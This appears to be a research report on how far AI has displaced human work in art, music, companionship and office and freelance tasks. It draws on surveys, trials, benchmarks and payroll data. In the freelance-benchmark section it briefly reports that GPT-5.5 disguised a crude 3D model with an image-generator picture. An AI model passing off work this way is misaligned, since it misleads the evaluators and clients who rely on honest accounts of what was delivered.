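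Price helps to explain why AI has taken so much more of the stock-image market than of music streaming, even though AI music did well in blind tests by 2024. A Deezer subscriber pays the same each month whatever they play and already has more human music than they could ever hear, so AI saves them nothing and adds little variety. Stock-image buyers also pay the same for AI and human images, but they often need a very specific picture that no photographer has taken. Companies that commission background music for adverts, shops or relaxation apps would save a composer's fee by using AI, but streaming figures would not show those composers' losses.

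### Illustration, galleries and concerts

| Market | AI compared with people | When people lost work |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial illustration | Bad at exact scenes in 2022, popular with lay viewers by 2024 | Freelance job posts from mid-2022, Pixiv uploads from October 2022 |
| Stock images | No blind test, software scored AI higher from 2023 | Human sales from 2023 |
| Recorded music for listeners | Level with independent musicians on short clips by 2024 | Little sign of loss by late 2026 |
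| Gallery art | Popular with lay viewers by 2024, as in illustration | No good measure |
| Live performance | No comparable AI performer | No sign that AI recordings have replaced it |

Commercial illustration is the clearest case of early displacement. Smaller client budgets and a weaker games industry probably explain part of the fall in freelance posts, but they don't explain the other evidence well. Artists on Pixiv earn money from viewers' subscriptions and requests, so a cut in advertising would not explain why illustrators there did worse than comic artists. Smaller advertising budgets should also have reduced total sales on the stock-image site, but total sales rose.

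In recorded music, by contrast, listeners mostly ignored AI songs, even though the songs did about as well as human-made ones in blind tests and cost almost nothing to make. Parity and low cost were not enough to draw listeners, although this has been tested in the market for only two years and Deezer's rules favour human musicians. Many fans also care who made the song. In the 2026 survey, 54% of people said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement.

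Gallery buyers pay for a particular artist's work, so a picture's appeal in a blind test has little to do with its price. A version of the Basquiat skull from the online test sold for $110 million in 2017, while the test's most popular picture was a café scene that a reader of the blog had generated with AI. The Basquiat sale predates image generators, so it can't show whether they have changed prices, but it does show that the premium goes to a few famous artists. Other painters sell partly on how their pictures look, and someone who wants an attractive print for the living room could choose AI.

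Concert audiences also pay to see particular people, much as chess fans follow Carlsen rather than a stronger engine. Recordings have been a cheap alternative to live music for more than a century without ending it, so cheaper AI recordings are unlikely to end it either. A hotel has less reason to insist on a human pianist in its lobby, but it could already play recordings, so AI would save it only a little more, mainly on licence fees.

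## Companionship: use before parity, displacement uncertain

Buying pictures and music leaves a record of sales and commissions, but most companionship is unpaid. If AI displaces friends and partners, the loss appears in how people spend their time. Therapists are the main exception, because they charge for conversations that some people now have with chatbots.

People still compare the options as a buyer would, though mostly on things other than money. Talking to a friend is free, but the friend may be asleep, may disapprove and will expect to be listened to in return. An AI companion, a program built for ongoing personal conversation, is available at any hour and requires nothing in return. If relying on it harms the user, the harm builds slowly, perhaps as fewer friendships a year later, and the user may not consider it when choosing whom to talk to tonight. Yutong Zhang, a Stanford researcher,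 calls AI companionship a "social snack" for this reason, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

### XiaoIce and Replika

Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014, with the personality of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper by its developers, reports 660 million "active users", but they count everyone who had subscribed, including people who tried it once and lost interest. Session length is a more informative measure of engagement. The average session lasted 23 turns, which they say is longer than a typical conversation between people.

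XiaoIce's developers also describe one man's use of it over about nine weeks. He began by testing what it could do, was discussing Japanese comics with it within two weeks, and by the seventh week talked to it almost every day and marvelled that it always answered in seconds. Two weeks later it was his first choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. The developers chose this example, and it does not show whom he would otherwise have turned to. They wrote that XiaoIce "can never replace a human companion".

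XiaoIce was a poor conversationalist. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), volunteers chatted with several systems, and other people judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The percentages of sensible and specific replies averaged 86% for people and 31% for XiaoIce. In a related test with fixed conversations, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35%.

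The test was somewhat unfair to XiaoIce, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points. Most volunteers shared one account, which confused XiaoIce's memory of the user, and the public version was limited at the time. Google, which ran the test, was also promoting a rival chatbot.

Replika, which Eugenia Kuyda launched in 2017, lets users design a friend or partner. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) put its users at almost 25 million. *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (MindSite News, 2026) gave the company's count as over 30 million, and Replika now reports more than 42 million.

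In July 2023 the company reported that Replika had 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). Fewer than one in ten of the people who had signed up were still active, but a quarter of active users were paying.

### How many people use AI for company

Three American surveys give very different answers, largely because they count different things. Robb and Mann surveyed teenagers for Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology (*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 2025). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed adults for the Pew Research Center (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), and Rainie and Husser surveyed adult internet users for Elon University (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026).

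| Survey | People | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| | | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| | | Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| | | Use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
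| Rainie and Husser, May 2026 | 4,031 adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months | 27% |

The Elon figure is the broadest of the adult measures because one of its seven uses is entertainment. Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 66% of the people it counts as companion users had used AI to amuse themselves, 32% to discuss their feelings and 20% when they felt lonely. The last two groups are about 9% and 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 10% and 4%. So about one American adult in ten talks to AI about feelings or personal troubles, and about one in twenty uses it for company.

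The teenage figure is harder to interpret. The survey described AI companions as "digital friends or characters" and excluded homework helpers, but it included ChatGPT when someone used it as a companion. *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Michael Robb, one of the researchers, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he still thought many were using companions. The answers support his doubt, because 46% of the teenagers regarded AI companions as a tool or program, and users' most common reasons for trying them were entertainment and curiosity. The 33% who reported a social use is a better estimate of companionship, though it counts practising conversations as a social use.

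A later survey cannot show whether the habit is growing, because it asked about every kind of AI, not just companions, and included younger children. In March 2026, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 said they had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). That is about a third of all children in this age group. In the 2025 survey, 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support.

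### Empathy with and without a label

AI reaches parity as a companion when talking to it makes people feel as understood, and relieves their loneliness as much, as talking to another person. It had met a narrow version of the first condition by the end of 2022. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT in December 2022 on 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on the forum Reddit. Health professionals, who did not know which answers were ChatGPT's, rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

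The conditions of the comparison favored ChatGPT. The doctors were unpaid and answering strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words against ChatGPT's 211. The judges were not the people who had asked for help.

*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) used recipients' own reports to measure how heard people felt when they described a difficult situation and received a reply. They felt more heard after a reply from AI than after one from a person, but less heard when they learned that the reply came from AI.

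In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed participants replies written by AI but attributed some of them to a person, to test whether the attribution mattered. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, the replies attributed to a person were rated more empathetic and supportive. Participants also consistently chose a human over AI when they wanted emotional engagement.

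The label matters more for companionship than for art, because Replika users know that no person is listening. The labelled result is therefore closer to the experience of using an AI companion, while the blind result measures the effect of the words alone.

### Loneliness and therapy trials

Trials of AI companions have found effects on loneliness ranging from clear relief to none. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The other person in such experiments is normally a stranger, which is a low standard for friendship, though it may be a realistic one for people with nobody to call.

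The benefit did not appear in a three-week trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day. Compared with the games, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, and people who chat because a researcher asks them to may differ from those who seek out a companion.

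The evidence on therapy chatbots is stronger, but it concerns treatment rather than companionship. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access for four weeks to Therabot, a treatment chatbot built by a Dartmouth College team, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on average with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a therapist.

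Because the comparison group received nothing, the trial cannot show that Therabot matches a therapist. Researchers also monitored its conversations, a safeguard that ordinary chatbot users lack. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can be worth using for people who would otherwise go without treatment.

Most users surveyed did not rate AI companions on par with friends or family. Among the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey, 67% found conversations with AI companions less satisfying than those with real friends, 21% about the same and 10% more satisfying. Among the adult companion users in Elon's survey, 59% would rather talk with friends or family, 27% valued both equally and 11% preferred AI. Yet 39% agreed that AI understood them better than most people do. Both can be true, since someone can feel poorly understood by most people and still prefer talking with a close friend or relative.

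A single date of parity would therefore be misleading. AI had arguably matched people by the end of 2022 at writing a single reply when the author was not identified. By mid-2026 it had not matched them at continuing companionship for most users, though a minority already regarded AI as an equal or better conversation partner.

### What users would otherwise have done

When a lonely person chats with AI instead of watching television, the AI isn't taking a human companion's place. Some of the earliest adopters seem to have been in this position. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, a study of 59 Replika users, found that 14 had started out of loneliness, often because they had few chances to see people or found company frightening, and that one of them was alone in hospital.

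In late 2021, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. Ninety per cent were lonely by a standard measure. In the main group of 976, 23% said Replika had encouraged contact with people and 8% said it had displaced some. The other 69% did not report either effect, so the often-quoted ratio of three to one comes from less than a third of the answers. The survey also excluded anyone who had quit the app within a month, and it relied on students to judge what their social lives would have been like without it.

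Surveys find more substitution when they ask directly about choosing AI over a person. In Robb and Mann's survey, 33% of teenage companion users had talked to AI instead of a real person about something important or serious. About half of these had done so only once or twice, and 4% of all users did so frequently. Choosing AI once does not show that a friendship weakened, since a teenager may talk to AI at midnight and to a friend the next day. Eighty per cent of the users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent more time with AI.

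Some of these conversations would never have happened with a person. In Elon's survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. Much use of AI for therapy may also be new, because about two-thirds of people with a known mental disorder never seek professional help, according to research that Maples and colleagues cite.

In the Pew survey, 72% of adult chatbot users said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships, 13% said that they helped and 15% that they hurt. Most of these users did not use chatbots for company, and people may not notice when chatbot use replaces contact with others, such as a phone call.

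### Taking AI away for two weeks

The best evidence of displacement comes from people who mostly used AI for practical tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day, and blocked access to more than thirty services. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants.

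Those who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. That would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also reported more in-person contact and more social interactions a day, and the gap in daily interactions widened over the two weeks. Their working hours did not change significantly.

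Participants' explanations suggest how a work tool can displace social contact. About 8% of those in the two-week group mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 19% of the answers, participants described seeking more interaction, for example by letting conversations run longer. But 42% described little or no change in their social lives, so the average probably reflects larger changes among a minority.

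Random assignment rules out the possibility that lonelier people chose to use more AI, but participants' expectations could still have affected the results. They knew they were giving something up, so some may have planned a more social fortnight because they expected to have the time, or reported what they thought the researchers wanted. The one-day comparison group reduces this problem but does not remove it.

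The loneliness gap was still there two weeks after the experiment, but only 442 people answered that survey, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the others. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, that could explain part of the lasting gap. The trial also cannot show what giving up Replika or Character.AI would do, because few participants used AI mainly for company.

### Whether heavy use causes isolation or follows from it

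Studies of companion users cover longer periods but are less able to separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, users who were more deeply involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link between chatbot involvement and in-person time was weak, with standardised coefficients of 0.14 to 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match.

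The researchers measured involvement with chatbots and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so heavy use might have crowded out friends, or people who had lost friends might have turned to chatbots. After the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later use, involvement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the follow-up survey.

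The study is more informative about how use develops. Among the 331 people still using chatbots a year later, the number who described a companionship role rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for company later, whatever their first purpose. Adoption surveys taken early in a product's life may therefore understate its later social use.

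Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt more emotionally isolated, and when they felt less socially connected, they later used chatbots more. The first result depended on a single question about isolation and did not hold for a broader measure of connection. The researchers urged caution because the analysis was exploratory, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

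*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* gives another reason why the results conflict. Students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. Those with good support offline got more of the benefit and less of the harm. If this pattern holds generally, the people with the fewest friends, who have the most reason to use a companion, are also the most at risk from using one.

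*How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a larger trial, which randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and socialised less with people. This does not settle whether chatbots displace human company, because the trial assigned the type of conversation but not the amount, and lonelier people may have talked for longer.

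Surveys of children have the same limitation. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The report offers both explanations without choosing between them. Overall, the evidence suggests that loneliness leads people to use AI, which then makes some of them slightly lonelier. The second effect is less certain, and its size among devoted companion users is unknown.

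### Character.AI's users and its bankruptcy

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and reached tens of millions of users, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. When Robb and Mann wrote their report, the company was marketing the service to children as young as 13. Families then sued over the deaths of minors who had used the service. In late 2025 the company barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

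Character.ai announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* reported in early December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. If the platform had at least 20 million users at its peak, the bid comes to less than two dollars per user.

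The surveys do not support the idea that Character.AI collapsed because people do not want AI companions. Three per cent of American adults used it in February 2026, eight months before the bankruptcy. The company failed to turn its audience into a secure business, possibly because of legal costs, the expense of running the models, the loss of younger users or competition from free products. The sale does not show how much each contributed.

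Companionship has also spread to products that do not specialise in it. In Elon's survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. A lonely person who switches from Character.AI to ChatGPT reduces the companion industry's revenue without spending more time with people.

Revenue is therefore a poor guide to displacement here. XiaoIce and Replika attracted huge numbers of users, many of whom paid nothing. Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues seem to have lost some human contact through an assistant they used mainly for work, and companion-app revenue figures would not include them. Some of Replika's paying subscribers may have had no human companion for the app to displace.

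### Applying the test to companionship

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Free AI companions become easy to get | 2014 in China, 2017 with Replika |
| A minority of users report less human contact | Late 2021, 8% of the main group of students on Replika |
| Professionals rate AI's written replies as more empathetic, without knowing the source | Replies from December 2022 |
| AI is as good as friends or family for most companion users | Not by May 2026 |
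| A randomised trial finds that giving up AI increases contact with people | Published in November 2026, for general assistants |

Mass use clearly came before parity. This alone does not count against the parity view, which is about displacement, and the students' reports from 2021 are too limited to count for much. The randomised trial is more of a problem for the view, because participants lost some human contact to AI while most companion users still preferred friends and family. A defender could reply that people turned to ChatGPT for answers, which it may well give better than a colleague, and that the lost conversation was a side effect. That is probably right, but the dimension fixed in advance for this role was feeling understood and less lonely, and a forecaster tracking that dimension would have missed the effect.

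The cost-and-availability view explains adoption well. People used XiaoIce when its replies often made little sense, and users of later companions valued that they were always available and didn't judge. The view explains displacement less well. People with nobody else to talk to have the strongest reason to accept a poor companion, but they also have the least human contact to lose. Free companions had been available for years before anyone ran a good trial of their effect on time spent with people, so the lack of a measured loss in the 2010s is weak evidence that there was none.

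People value the same sympathetic words less when they believe a machine wrote them, which is some evidence for a human premium. The premium does not protect every conversation, since a third of teenagers who use AI companions have taken something serious to AI instead of a person, and many adults tell it things they keep from everyone else. The premium seems to protect close relationships better than casual contact. AI can remove casual contact, such as asking a colleague a question, without anyone deciding to replace a friend.

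## Evidence across many occupations

The five cases may give a distorted picture because researchers study roles that AI has visibly changed, and because the work in all five can be delivered on a screen or by phone. Tests on thousands of tasks and payroll records for millions of workers provide a broader check, although the tests measure what AI can do and the records show only who has a job.

### Minimally sufficient work on thousands of tasks

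The study by Mertens and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group uses more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers. Its tasks come from nearly every US occupational group, including construction and farming, but cover only the parts of a job that involve text. The models gave usable answers most often in installation, maintenance and repair (69%) and least often in legal work (49.8%). These rates are no reason to expect mechanics to lose work before lawyers, because the models can write up repairs but can't carry them out.

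The researchers extrapolated to 2030 from the best models' recent gains, such as the rise from about 60% to 70% on 90-minute tasks.

| Standard | All 41 models, average | Best models, projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

Each range covers tasks of different lengths. The projection assumes that AI keeps improving at its 2024–25 pace. The researchers consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

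"Minimally sufficient" is a lower standard than parity, and about one answer in ten met it without matching an average worker. On the cost-and-availability view, a buyer can already use those answers, but on the parity view, a firm with a competent employee has no reason to. The gap between the share of answers that are minimally sufficient and the share that match an average worker is projected to be only one to three points by 2030, so for tasks like these the two views would soon predict nearly the same date.

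The ratings are also a weaker test of parity than a blind comparison, because the raters never saw a person's answer and had to imagine what an average worker would produce. Each task included all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or talking to anyone.

Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for a task that took a person ten times as long. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, so the researchers expect AI to improve gradually across most text work instead of suddenly mastering one group of tasks after another. At a 70% success rate, three answers in ten still need more work, and someone has to identify them.

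### Office documents and freelance projects

Two other tests compare AI's work directly with a professional's, and their results seem to contradict each other. For *GDPval*, a test built at OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals averaging 14 years' experience to write tasks from 44 occupations. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

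By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons, called 14% a tie and preferred the professional's work in the remaining 26%. On this measure, AI passed experienced professionals within a few months. The blinding was imperfect, since some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

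*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's. An agent succeeded only if its work was at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would have accepted it. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

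| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks came from | Professionals devised them | Mostly projects that freelancers had completed |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets and emails | 3D models, animations, designs and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in late 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. In results from mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies have since released stronger models.

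The same model can be near parity on one test and far from it on the other. GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks at a high effort setting. At a medium setting, it completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in Scale Labs' public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The difference in effort cannot plausibly explain such a large gap.

The kind of work explains much of the difference. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, which language models do well. The freelance projects mostly require pictures, video, sound or 3D models, which AI agents have to produce with professional software that they operate clumsily. Some of the agents' tools were also second-best. For example, they had to use a free alternative to Photoshop, which does not run on their Linux computers.

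A freelance project also has more ways to fail. In Scale Labs' analysis of failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Any one of these flaws can make a client reject the whole job. In a later project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator to disguise its crude 3D model.

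The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken a person longer. AI can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it still fails to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Both tests leave out much of a real job, because neither lets the AI ask the client what they want. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context. Epoch AI has since run a test closer to ordinary employment, using tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for people.

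In November 2026, OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is a small research organisation, so its tasks are a narrow sample, but its staff know what good work on them looks like.

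Demand for some freelance work fell long before AI could do most freelance projects from start to finish. Clients were already posting fewer image-making jobs in 2022 and 2023, but in late 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could match the freelancer on only one project in 40. The comparison is not exact, because the index contains little writing or translation, the kinds of work that declined most. The agents' few early successes were concentrated in tasks such as logos, advertisements, sound effects and short reports, which are also the kind of small job that a client can easily take away from a freelancer.

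### When AI is worth trying

A buyer can gain from AI that usually fails if it is cheap to try and its failures are easy to spot. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that models finished GDPval's tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, so most of the cost is in checking the output. Graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, while experts took seven hours on average to complete a task.

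Suppose an expert spends an hour checking the AI's draft and does the seven-hour task by hand if the draft is not good enough. With the 47.6% success rate of 2025, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours. At 74%, it is 2.8 hours. Trying AI first saves time once more than one draft in seven is usable, which is far below parity. The calculation assumes that the expert notices every bad draft, and it treats a draft as usable only if it is at least as good as a professional's.

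Freelance projects are less favourable to AI. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 of computing per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, while the median project had cost $200. If the AI spent its whole budget, a client who tried Fable 5 on randomly chosen projects would need them to be worth about $950 each to break even ($150 ÷ 0.158). The figure for Opus 4.8 is $600, because it succeeds half as often but costs a third as much, so it is the better buy on many projects. Most projects did not use the full budget, so the real thresholds are lower, and a client who sent AI only the logos and sound effects would do better still.

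Checking work is hard to automate. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A company that relied on such a judge would accept much work that its clients would reject.

In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues at MIT asked how much work was worth automating with computer vision, software that interprets images. Only 23% of the wages that US employers paid for vision tasks went to work that a machine could do more cheaply at the time. In their example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A vision system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to build and run, so even one as accurate as the bakers would not have displaced any of them.

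Much of that cost came from training a system for one task. Many firms can now skip that training because general-purpose models can interpret a photograph from a written instruction. Prices are also falling quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matches OpenAI's earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol costs $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, so a task that needed 100,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output would cost 40 cents.

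The 23% figure is therefore probably too low today, but cost still matters. The bakery has to install and connect a camera and decide who responds to its warnings. Mertens and colleagues note that these "last-mile" costs may be substantial, especially for small firms. The most capable models also remain expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Buyers for those tasks will choose a cheaper, weaker model or keep a person, whatever the best model can do.

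### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined whether people have lost jobs to AI, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect.

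They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If it had also risen by 10% in the exposed occupations, every 100 jobs there would have become 110 instead of 89, so the shortfall was 19%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall.

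The firms did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others, and base pay hardly changed. Because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, the loss barely changes the total.

Employment trends also differed by how people used AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its Claude models to hand over a task or to get help with it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. Where people mostly used AI for help, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

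### Interest rates and other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Expensive borrowing makes companies cut back on hiring, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have jobs. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet are among the researchers who have proposed higher rates as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring.

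Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations lost ground whether rate sensitivity was high or low. In the August revision, adjusting for interest rates only reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

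This is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, but it relies on rough data. The measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and does not distinguish young workers from old. The researchers also concede that the decline became significant only in 2024 once they allowed for changes in each firm's overall employment. Something other than AI therefore probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

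Other objections have more force:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Adjusting for this halves the gap, from about 18 points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, or it may remove the effect of something else that has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.
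- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT. Of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid the boom. The other 17 took young workers below their position in 2018 and 2019.
- **The sample.** ADP's data over-represent large firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a national census survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

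*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes its findings as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. It also acknowledges that results which account for each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. Still, AI has probably reduced junior hiring since 2024. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom do not easily explain why the gap is still widening or why it is concentrated where people hand tasks to AI. The 19% figure is more likely to overstate AI's effect than to understate it.

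### Parity with juniors, or good enough and cheap

A defender of the parity view can argue that AI displaced junior workers because it had caught up with them. Young workers lost the most ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates offer mostly codified knowledge, so AI may have matched them years before it could match a colleague with a decade of experience.

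No test in this section can confirm that AI has reached parity with junior workers. Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI with veterans, Mazeika and colleagues with established freelancers, and Mertens and colleagues with an imagined average worker. A fair test would compare AI's work with that of people in their first year or two of a job, using graders who don't know which is which. Without such a test, parity with juniors can explain hiring figures after they come out but could not have been used to predict them.

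Juniors are also the workers whom a cheap, imperfect AI can most easily undercut, because firms already pay someone to check their work. Suppose a junior costs $60,000 a year and a senior colleague paid $80 an hour spends 300 hours reviewing the junior's work, for a total of $84,000. If AI costs $2,000 and needs 500 hours of review, the total is $42,000. The AI costs half as much even though it needs two-thirds more review. This calculation leaves out the value of training a future senior, which a firm may ignore if it expects to hire experienced people from elsewhere.

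The timing fits this explanation slightly better. In mid-2024, when the decline in junior hiring was becoming clear, the best models still failed to produce minimally sufficient work on about four in ten tasks that take an hour and a half. Many juniors' drafts would fail too, so this failure rate does not rule out parity with juniors. But it is hard to call those models an equal replacement for a junior employee, who can also open files, ask questions and learn the firm's habits.

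Research on customer service complicates both explanations. It found that an AI assistant helped beginners most, which should make a junior with AI a cheaper alternative to an experienced worker. Yet the payroll data show firms hiring fewer juniors and keeping their experienced staff. That makes sense if firms are using AI to do juniors' tasks rather than to help juniors do them, as the data on Claude's use suggest.

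The records for experienced workers fit poorly with a strong version of the cost-and-availability view, because they show no measurable job losses by June 2026, three and a half years after cheap language models became available. They do not yet count against the parity view, since AI passed professionals on GDPval only a few months before the payroll data end. Using that result to date the first job losses would still have put them one to two years too late for workers under 26.

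## What forecasters predicted and what happened

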